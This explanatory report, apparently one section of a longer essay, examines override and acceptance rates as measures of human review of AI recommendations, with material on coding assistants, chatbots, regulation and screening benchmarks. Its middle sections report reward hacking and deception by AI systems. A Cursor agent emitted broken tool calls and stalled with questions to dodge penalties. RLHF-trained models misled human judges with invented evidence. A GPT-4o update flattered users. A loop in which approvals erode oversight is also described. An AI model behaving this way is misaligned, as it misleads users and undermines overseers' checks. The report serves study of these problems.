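Only the drop in the error rate makes decisions better. A developer who sees only the override rate can't tell which of the four has happened, and one change to the software can cause several at once. For example, a well-written summary of a long case file may make a recommendation easier to check but also more convincing when it's wrong.

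### Coding assistants that learn from acceptance

Code completion tools provide the clearest examples, because programmers accept or ignore their suggestions many times an hour. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company optimized the original version of its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, which people readily accept but which save little typing. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

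Developers still use acceptance to decide between models. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an experiment in which some users were randomly assigned a version of Copilot without the separate completion model. Those users accepted 22% fewer suggestions, and 19% less accepted text was still in place after 30 seconds, so the developers went back to training. The 30-second measure can capture obvious mistakes that a programmer deletes right away, but it misses bugs that show up the next day.

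Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its suggestion model directly on users' responses. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the scoring. The model gets 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it suggests nothing. A suggestion therefore scores above zero on average only if users would accept it more than 25% of the time.

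Under the same scoring, training would discourage version X's errors and encourage version Y's. Reviewers accept 20% of X's errors, so an average error scores −0.05. They accept 60% of Y's, so an average error scores 0.35. A correct recommendation scores 0.73, so the model still does best by being right when it can, but when it can't, a convincing error scores better than making no recommendation.

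Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected. This helps in a code editor, where unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it would be riskier with medication alerts. Doctors in the Seoul emergency department dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant warnings, so a filter trained on their responses might learn to withhold some warnings that patients needed.

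Cursor has also documented two cases in which training taught a model to avoid rejection by giving users nothing to reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding agent that the company can update every five hours using people's reactions. The agent reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. At first, the developers threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by producing a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring. They write that the editing rate would otherwise have fallen steeply.

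Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and complain when the agent doesn't do it. They treat each trick as a bug report. This is a fair description of both cases, but both left obvious traces in the logs, and a wrong edit that looks plausible might leave none. It would stay in the code and draw no complaint, which would improve two figures Cursor reports for the new version: the share of edits that persist (up 2.28%) and the share of users who send a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%).

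### More convincing without being more correct

Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second "reward" model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF made models better at a task or only better at winning approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had up to 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

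Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised the share of outputs that were correct. In one of the story setups, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tended to run while failing others.

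*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later check of the experiment by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. The researchers then repeated one of the three setups with a newer model, the full stories and some other fixes, and accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it didn't trade accuracy for approval.

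Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges. The original study's first author told them that judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the full stories either, but they reply that those judges had other information to go on. Their criticism makes the 2024 results weak evidence about how companies normally train chatbots. But the flawed setup resembles some review desks. The Cigna doctors who signed denials without seeing patients' records had about as much information as the reward model. A system trained on their signatures could learn what doctors sign, but not which denials were right.

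Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead them, and say that this has happened in real products. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

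Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their response. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. OpenAI hasn't separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, but the launch decision is a clear example of choosing a version because people approved of it.

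Developers can also give models additional training solely to make them more persuasive, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes. One method was to have models imitate the most successful conversations from an earlier study. The additional training raised one model's persuasive effect from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, at least matching the much larger GPT-4o. The study was about politics, not the review of recommendations, but it shows that training can make a model more persuasive without making it bigger.

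Reviewers' ability to notice that a system has become persuasive but less accurate depends partly on what they learn about the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got feedback were persuaded more often by an assistant that had been helpful before than by one that hadn't. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. The assistant persuaded people in 42% of cases when it could hold a conversation and in 17% when it could only give a fixed hint. A company could therefore reduce overrides by delivering the same recommendation through a chat.

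### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could make this worse over time. An alert overseer may study an AI agent's plan and withhold approval, while a tired one may approve the same plan because the explanation reads well. If developers count such approvals as successes, training will favor confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those features make it harder for the next overseer to stay alert, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence of good work. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval and approval no longer shows that someone has checked.

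The formula for the override rate suggests why such a loop could speed up. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct output, correcting 100 errors removes 78 overrides. If tired reviewers catch only 40%, it removes 38. At the 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, it would remove about 12. If the catch rate falls to 2%, reviewers override right and wrong output equally often, so correcting errors doesn't lower the override rate. As review gets worse, developers therefore gain less by fixing errors and have more reason to make them harder to notice.

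Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their position paper does not test it experimentally. There is separate evidence that people get tired of approving prompts and that training on users' ratings can go wrong, but the paper gives no case in which approvals from tired users made later versions of an agent harder to oversee. It also notes that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which would reduce the influence of both tired users' approvals and careful rejections on training.

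### Counting conversations that never reach a person

Customers who give up on a chatbot and ask for a person are overriding it in a loose sense. Companies often measure the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent. Steve Blood, an executive at the contact-center software company Five9, explained its appeal in CX Today's *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers*. A company that contains 100,000 inquiries a week, at €5 each, can claim to save €26 million a year. Blood says companies use the containment rate because "it's the easiest thing to measure", but he thinks it gives them the wrong incentives.

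Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It helps 400 of them, 200 leave without an answer and 400 ask for a person, so the containment rate is 60%. If the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 400 who would have asked for one give up instead, the rate rises to 70%, although the chatbot still helps only 400 people.

Some vendors are paid by a similar count. Businesses that use Fin, Intercom's AI customer-service agent, pay 99 cents for each resolution, according to Stripe, which provides the billing software. Fin's published terms include "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. Intercom therefore earns the same from a customer who got an answer and one who gave up. The terms also count an outcome when Fin completes a procedure that ends by passing the customer to a person, which limits the incentive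 to hold on to customers.

Developers don't have to interpret silence as satisfaction. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small language model on users' reactions, and its labeling instructions don't count silence or moving on without a word as a clear verdict. This leaves developers with less data but avoids teaching the model that people who gave up were satisfied.

In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that chatbots could trap customers in a "doom loop" of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a human representative, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023). The bureau also found that older customers and those whose main language wasn't English could get stuck in these loops, according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*.

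A more recent case is the AI phone bot at the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits. *Glitchy Social Security chatbot faces backlash* (Tahir, 2025) describes John McGing, who called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot intercepted the call, and he couldn't reach a person. Government Executive (2025) mentions news reports of long waits, disconnected calls, and the bot failing to put callers through. The agency said the bot handled nearly 41% of calls in July 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many callers got what they needed.

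The Social Security Administration says its phone service improved. The average time to answer a call fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven in September, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. The agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) says an audit found the published phone figures accurate. Nextgov covered the same audit under the headline *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Both could be right if the published average left out some of the time callers spent waiting.

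It isn't clear how much the bot contributed to callers' difficulties. The agency's staff had shrunk from about 57,000 to about 51,400, and it was handling 65% more calls than the year before, which would have made it harder to reach a person anyway. These accounts show that a bot can handle a large share of calls while some callers still can't get help, but they don't show that the agency had a target for keeping calls away from staff.

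Many customer service conversations that end without a human agent are successful. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 50% said generative AI made customer service easier. But 87% said it was essential for companies that use it to offer a way to reach a human agent.

### Why developers still want the data

Developers can make a strong case against these concerns, because overrides are real evidence of errors and ignoring them would be wasteful. In the example at the start of this section, 800 of the 980 recommendations that reviewers overrode under version X were wrong, and even under Y, 480 of 656 were. OpenAI makes the same point about its own ratings, saying a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Jackson and colleagues add that developers can simulate a user's computer much more easily than the user, so real reactions contain information that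 developers can't get from tests.

This is a good argument for studying each override and fixing its cause, but a weaker one for choosing the version with the fewest overrides, because that total also depends on errors that people didn't notice. Someone can improve the software by reading the 800 overridden errors without knowing about the other 200, but will choose the worse version if they compare only the override rates of 9.8% and 6.6%.

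Even careful use of overrides has a limit, because reviewers don't override the errors they miss. Suppose the developers of version X correct all 800 errors that reviewers caught and introduce no new ones. The 200 errors that reviewers missed remain. If reviewers keep missing them and still wrongly override 2% of correct output, the override rate falls to about 2%. The software makes 80% fewer errors, but the number of uncaught errors hasn't changed. All 196 overrides of the new version would reject correct recommendations, and training on them would make the software worse.

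## Minimum rates, paired measures and other remedies

A manager who distrusts a low override rate can set a minimum rate that reviewers must reach. Regulators have given the idea some encouragement, because they are suspicious of reviewers who always agree. In 2019 the ICO wanted organizations' risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Under that test, a reviewer who always agrees but can show a genuine assessment would not be flagged.

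### What regulators ask of reviewers

The ICO's concern comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. Article 22 of the EU law generally bars organizations from letting software alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a benefit or a loan. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. European regulators say the rule still applies if a reviewer routinely accepts the software's output without influencing the result. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

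The UK loosened its version on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The line between human and automated decisions still matters, because the safeguards apply only to automated ones. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of its guidance on the new rules, reviewers should assess the decision while they can still affect it, have discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's limitations, and take account of the data used. They should do this every time, so ad hoc spot checks aren't enough. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft in March 2026, and the final text will inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

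A desk's override rate can't show whether its reviewers meet this standard. Suppose they read 500 of 1,000 cases, override 100 of those, and approve the 500 they didn't read. The override rate is 10%, which looks healthy, but half of the people affected got a decision without meaningful human involvement.

Rubber-stamping isn't automatically illegal in the UK. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that employers may choose between consistent human involvement and automated decisions with safeguards. An employer that chooses automation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person review it. If the employer mistakes rubber-stamping for human involvement, applicants may get neither a real reviewer nor the safeguards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) also advises organizations to track these reviews, because frequent reversals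 may indicate problems with the system. SR 11-7 took a similar view of banks' overrides.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly covers how developers design "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruiting and managing workers. According to the blog essay *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limitations, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The essay gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

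The EDPS's TechDispatch paper, which is explicitly advice and not legal interpretation, recommends outside audits of how much reviewers depend on a system. It cites an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The auditors found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS takes this figure as a reason to ask whether officers are exercising their own judgment, but allows that it may reflect trust in the tool.

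None of these texts sets a minimum or maximum override rate. The ICO comes closest in *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, where it expects organizations to set target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances for the software when they test it. For overrides, the toolkit calls only for a log with reasons.

### Floors, bands and token overrides

Some consultants go further than the regulators. The vendor iCentric calls a zero override rate over many months "a governance red flag", and 4Spot Consulting warns recruiters about very low and very high rates. Together, these warnings imply an acceptable range but don't specify its limits. They show what firms recommend, not whether keeping rates within a range improves decisions.

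The number of cases and the software's error rate determine whether a long run without overrides is alarming. Suppose 1% of recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors and never override a correct recommendation. They would have about a 45% chance of making no overrides in 100 cases, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of making none in 1,000 cases. If only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong, the chance of no overrides in 1,000 cases is again about 45%. Many months without an override may therefore be no cause for concern when reviewers handle few cases and the software is accurate.

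Making the minimum compulsory creates a different problem, because it can force reviewers to override correct recommendations. If a company sets a minimum override rate of 5% at a desk where 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers must override 50, including at least 30 that are correct.

| | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct ones overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, no floor | 26 | 16 | 10 | 14 |
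| Careful reviewer who adds 24 random overrides | 50 | 16 | 34 | 38 |
| Rubber-stamper, no floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Rubber-stamper who rejects every 20th case | 50 | 1 | 49 | 68 |

The careful reviewer falls below the minimum rate because they work well, and can meet it only by rejecting sound recommendations. The rubber-stamping reviewer meets it without reading anything and makes more than three times as many wrong decisions as before. Reviewers may instead make harmless token overrides, such as moving a mark by one point, but then the minimum rate changes only the override log.

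A low override rate is more useful as a reason to inspect some cases, with no consequence for the reviewer until someone has looked at them. Reviewers who dislike inspections would still have some reason to add token overrides, but much less than if their pay depended on the rate.

### Leaving the rate out of individual appraisals

If nobody's pay or job depends on their own override rate, a correct override no longer counts against the person who made it. The organization can still track the rate for each type of recommendation, which the software owner needs. It loses little by ignoring individual rates over short periods, because much of the difference between reviewers can then be chance.

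The change has a drawback, because some reviewers do override badly. An employer can find them by tracking how each manager's hires turn out, as Hoffman and colleagues did, and can appraise managers on those results instead.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Staff at Allegheny and naviHealth described pressure to agree, but no researcher compared them with similar staff whose managers ignored the number. The Allegheny workers' guesses about an unstated limit suggest that managers can also keep up the pressure without an appraisal. TechDispatch describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put the company's interests first, whether the company had stated or only implied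 them. Staff who know that their manager wants few overrides may therefore override less even without a formal target. A team-wide rate is also close to a personal one when the team has only three people.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as rejecting

Many forms ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees, as the Home Office's immigration tool does. Asking for a reason either way would remove the extra effort of overriding. If agreeing takes effort m and overriding takes effort k, the override threshold becomes

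q > (O + k − m)/(A + O).

In the earlier example, where the blame is 10 for either mistake and overriding takes an effort of 4, making agreement take the same effort lowers the threshold for overriding from 70% to 50%.

*When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* summarizes an experiment that supports part of this reasoning. Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants who had to type the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The experiment varied how much effort it took to disagree, so it doesn't show what happens when agreeing takes more effort. Someone who has to justify every answer might read faster.

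Writing reasons also takes time away from overrides. The hypothetical reviewer with a quota of 60 cases a day had time for 9 overrides. If a written reason adds a minute to each agreement, there is time for only 6, and the manager would have to lower the quota to about 51 cases to make time for 9 again. A single tick for either answer takes less time but gives developers less detail about what went wrong.

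Reviewers who have to explain hundreds of agreements will probably start pasting in the same sentence. For work that isn't urgent, TechDispatch suggests instead that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. A first judgment is harder to copy than a reason, because the reviewer doesn't yet know which answer to justify. The organization can then see how often reviewers abandon their own view after seeing the recommendation, and whether they were right to. But reviewers have to do the full job on every case, so the software saves much less time.

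### Checking a random sample of both kinds of decision

Having a second person review a random sample of decisions makes it possible to estimate the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, which a count of overrides doesn't measure. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 recommendations a month and override 1,000. The second reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen overrides and judges 80 of them right, then examines 200 randomly chosen agreements and finds that 4 let an error through. Scaled up to the full month, this gives about 800 caught errors and 180 missed ones, a catch rate of about 82%.

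Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true number of missed errors could plausibly be from about 50 to 450, which would put the catch rate between 64% and 94%. If the second reviewer examined 1,000 agreements and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to about 74% to 88%. At 15 minutes a case, the smaller check takes 75 hours and the larger one takes 275. An organization could run the smaller check every month and combine the results over a year, as long as the software doesn't change much during that time.

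The second reviewer makes mistakes too. If this person wrongly objects to 1% of sound agreements, about 2 of the 4 errors in the smaller sample will not be real errors. This is a realistic concern, since the experts who rated the medication alerts in Seoul agreed only moderately with one another. TechDispatch distinguishes a check in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision from one in which both people judge the case without knowing the other's answer. Independent judgments suit this purpose better, because a second reviewer who sees the first answer may be inclined to accept it.

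Sampling happens after the decision has taken effect, so it may come too late for a person whose claim was wrongly refused, and it doesn't directly help people outside the sample. The EDPS therefore recommends checking high-risk or uncertain cases more often. An organization that does this must give those cases less weight when it estimates the overall catch rate. Sampling measures how well people review, but under the ICO's draft it can't replace the review.

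Planted test cases, like the fictional threats that security software inserts into X-ray screening, directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Managers can use an independently measured AI error rate to work out how often perfect reviewers would override the AI.

### Time for each override

Some managers can fix the problem by counting minutes instead of cases. With an allowance of 5 minutes for each agreement and 25 for each override, a reviewer who needs to override 20% of recommendations would clear about 53 cases in a 480-minute day instead of 60, and would still have done a full day's work. To get through all 60, the desk would need 12.5% more staff time. In its toolkit, the ICO asks for manageable caseloads but doesn't suggest how to calculate them.

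Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of rewarding volume. Between 2016 and 2019, its software compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and generated debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS's TechDispatch, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. More time for review wouldn't have helped if managers had kept those targets. The scheme also had other serious faults, so this account doesn't show how much harm better checking would have prevented.

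A time allowance can reward needless overrides. A reviewer who makes a trivial change in 10 minutes and gets credit for 25 has gained 15 minutes. Crediting only the time spent removes that gain, but a reviewer can inflate the recorded time by leaving a file open during lunch. The measures that *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* proposes to read beside the override rate, such as review time and how often reviewers open the source evidence, have the same weakness, because they can show that someone never opened a file but not that anyone read it.

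### Protecting reviewers from blame

In its 2019 post, the ICO wanted reviewers to have the authority to override a system and to be confident that nobody would penalize them for it. In a related post, the ICO told organizations to give staff "the appropriate authority, incentives and support" to do so. An employer can do this by judging an override on what the reviewer knew at the time, even if the software turns out to have been right. This lowers O, the blame for a mistaken override, so reviewers need less certainty before they object.

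The Kentucky bail study suggests that such protection can change decisions, if Albright is right that judges became more lenient because the legislature would share the blame. But an employer's promise not to reprimand staff won't stop customers or courts from blaming them. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes four experiments on lending decisions, in which 1,801 people judged how responsible a decision maker was. They rated a person working with an AI system about 10 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than a person working with another person.

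Protecting only those who override can lead reviewers to override too often. If the blame for wrongly overriding (O) falls from 10 to 2 while the blame for wrongly agreeing stays at 10, the threshold drops to 17%. At the hypothetical desk of 1,000 cases, a threshold that low led to 130 wrong decisions, compared with 90 at a threshold of 50%. Reasonable agreements therefore need the same protection. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, organizations look for causes in the system's design, alerts and procedures before blaming the operator.

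Someone also has to decide what was reasonable, which takes time and is prone to hindsight bias. Another drawback is that protection covers people who override confidently and badly, like most of the judges in the bail study. An employer can address this without punishing any particular override, by offering them training and feedback on their results or, if those don't help, by limiting the kinds of cases in which they may override.

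### Recall and detection in breast screening

Breast screening programs faced a similar measurement problem long before AI, and they deal with it by reading the recall rate and the cancer detection rate together. The recall rate is the share of women whom radiologists call back for further tests because something on their mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, looks suspicious. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

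A recall resembles an override because most images are normal, just as recommendations are usually correct, and the radiologist has to pick out the few abnormal ones. Let p be the share of women with cancer, h the share of those women who are recalled, and f the share of healthy women who are recalled. The recall rate is then p·h + (1 − p)·f, the same formula as the override rate. The detection rate is p·h if the further tests find every cancer among the women recalled. Subtracting the detection rate from the recall rate then gives the share of women who had a false alarm, which can't be worked out from either rate alone.

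The American College of Radiology's benchmarks for acceptable performance are a recall rate of 5% to 12% and at least 2.5 cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The table applies them to four hypothetical radiologists who each screen 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer.

| Radiologist | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Benchmarks met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 9% | 5.0 | Both |
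| Recalls only the most obvious cases | 3% | 2.4 | Neither |
| Recalls at the slightest doubt | 20% | 5.5 | Detection |
| Recalls 9% of women at random | 9% | 0.5 | Recall |

A radiologist who recalls women at random would pass any test of the recall rate alone, just as a reviewer who rejects every 20th case meets a minimum override rate, but the radiologist's detection rate would be low. A radiologist who recalls one woman in five finds the most cancers, but the high recall rate means that many healthy women have further tests.

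Carney and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography*, based limits like these on the judgment of expert radiologists. They estimated that if every radiologist outside the limits improved enough to meet them, screening 100,000 women would find 14 more cancers and cause 880 fewer false alarms. The study simulated this improvement, so it doesn't show that publishing the limits would produce it.

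*National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman et al., 2017) found that most radiologists in a US research network met the detection benchmark but that almost half recalled more women than recommended. Radiologists may worry more about missing a cancer, which can bring a lawsuit, than about an unnecessary recall. If so, paired measures balance each other much less when people fear the consequences of failing only one.

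Small numbers are a problem here too. A radiologist who screens 1,000 women a year and finds 5 cancers on average will fall below the benchmark, with 2 or fewer, in about 12% of years by chance alone. Programs therefore need several years of results before they can judge one radiologist.

The screening benchmarks depend on biopsies, which eventually confirm whether a recalled woman has cancer, and on records of cancers that appear between screenings, which reveal some of the misses. Most review desks have nothing comparable, so they would have to get their second measure by re-examining a sample of cases, with all of that method's drawbacks. They could then pair the override rate with the share of sampled agreements with the AI that turned out to be wrong.

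The detection rate matters more when radiologists use AI. TechDispatch describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. If an AI system wrongly cleared some mammograms that radiologists would otherwise have flagged for recall, the recall rate would fall. That could look like greater efficiency, and the harm would show only in the detection rate or in later cancers.

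### When the second measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to any replacement for the override rate. Reviewers rewarded for a high catch rate can override almost everything, while those rewarded for a low false override rate can override almost nothing. Defenders of paired measures reply that gaming one number makes the other worse, so the pair should lose its meaning more slowly than either number alone.

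The signal detection model shows how this could work. Of the two desks that looked alike under the 5% ceiling, one has reviewers with a d′ of 2 and the other has reviewers with a d′ of 1, and each desk has 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Suppose managers replace the ceiling with two targets, catching at least 60 errors and overriding no more than 70 correct recommendations. The reviewers with a d′ of 2 already meet both targets at their current threshold, where they catch 69 errors and override 60 correct recommendations. The reviewers with a d′ of 1 would have to override about 205 correct recommendations to catch 60 errors, and they would catch only about 34 errors if they overrode 70 correct recommendations. They can't meet both targets by becoming more or less suspicious, so they would have to get better at telling right from wrong recommendations, perhaps with more time or better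 information.

That advantage depends on someone else deciding which recommendations were wrong. If the reviewers' own manager picks the people who re-examine the sample and wants both numbers to look good, lenient judgments would improve both, since a second reviewer who rarely finds fault will report few missed errors and few mistaken overrides. Screening programs are better protected because a biopsy result is hard to manipulate, although a program could still inflate its detection rate by counting very small cancers that might never have caused harm.

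An organization can make collusion harder by having people outside the desk judge the sample and by replacing them regularly. TechDispatch lists term limits or rotation for auditors among the proposals of the researcher Johann Laux, who wants institutions to assume that overseers may also be biased or mistaken. However, the people who have been at the desk longest often know the work best, and a newcomer may mark a good override as an error.
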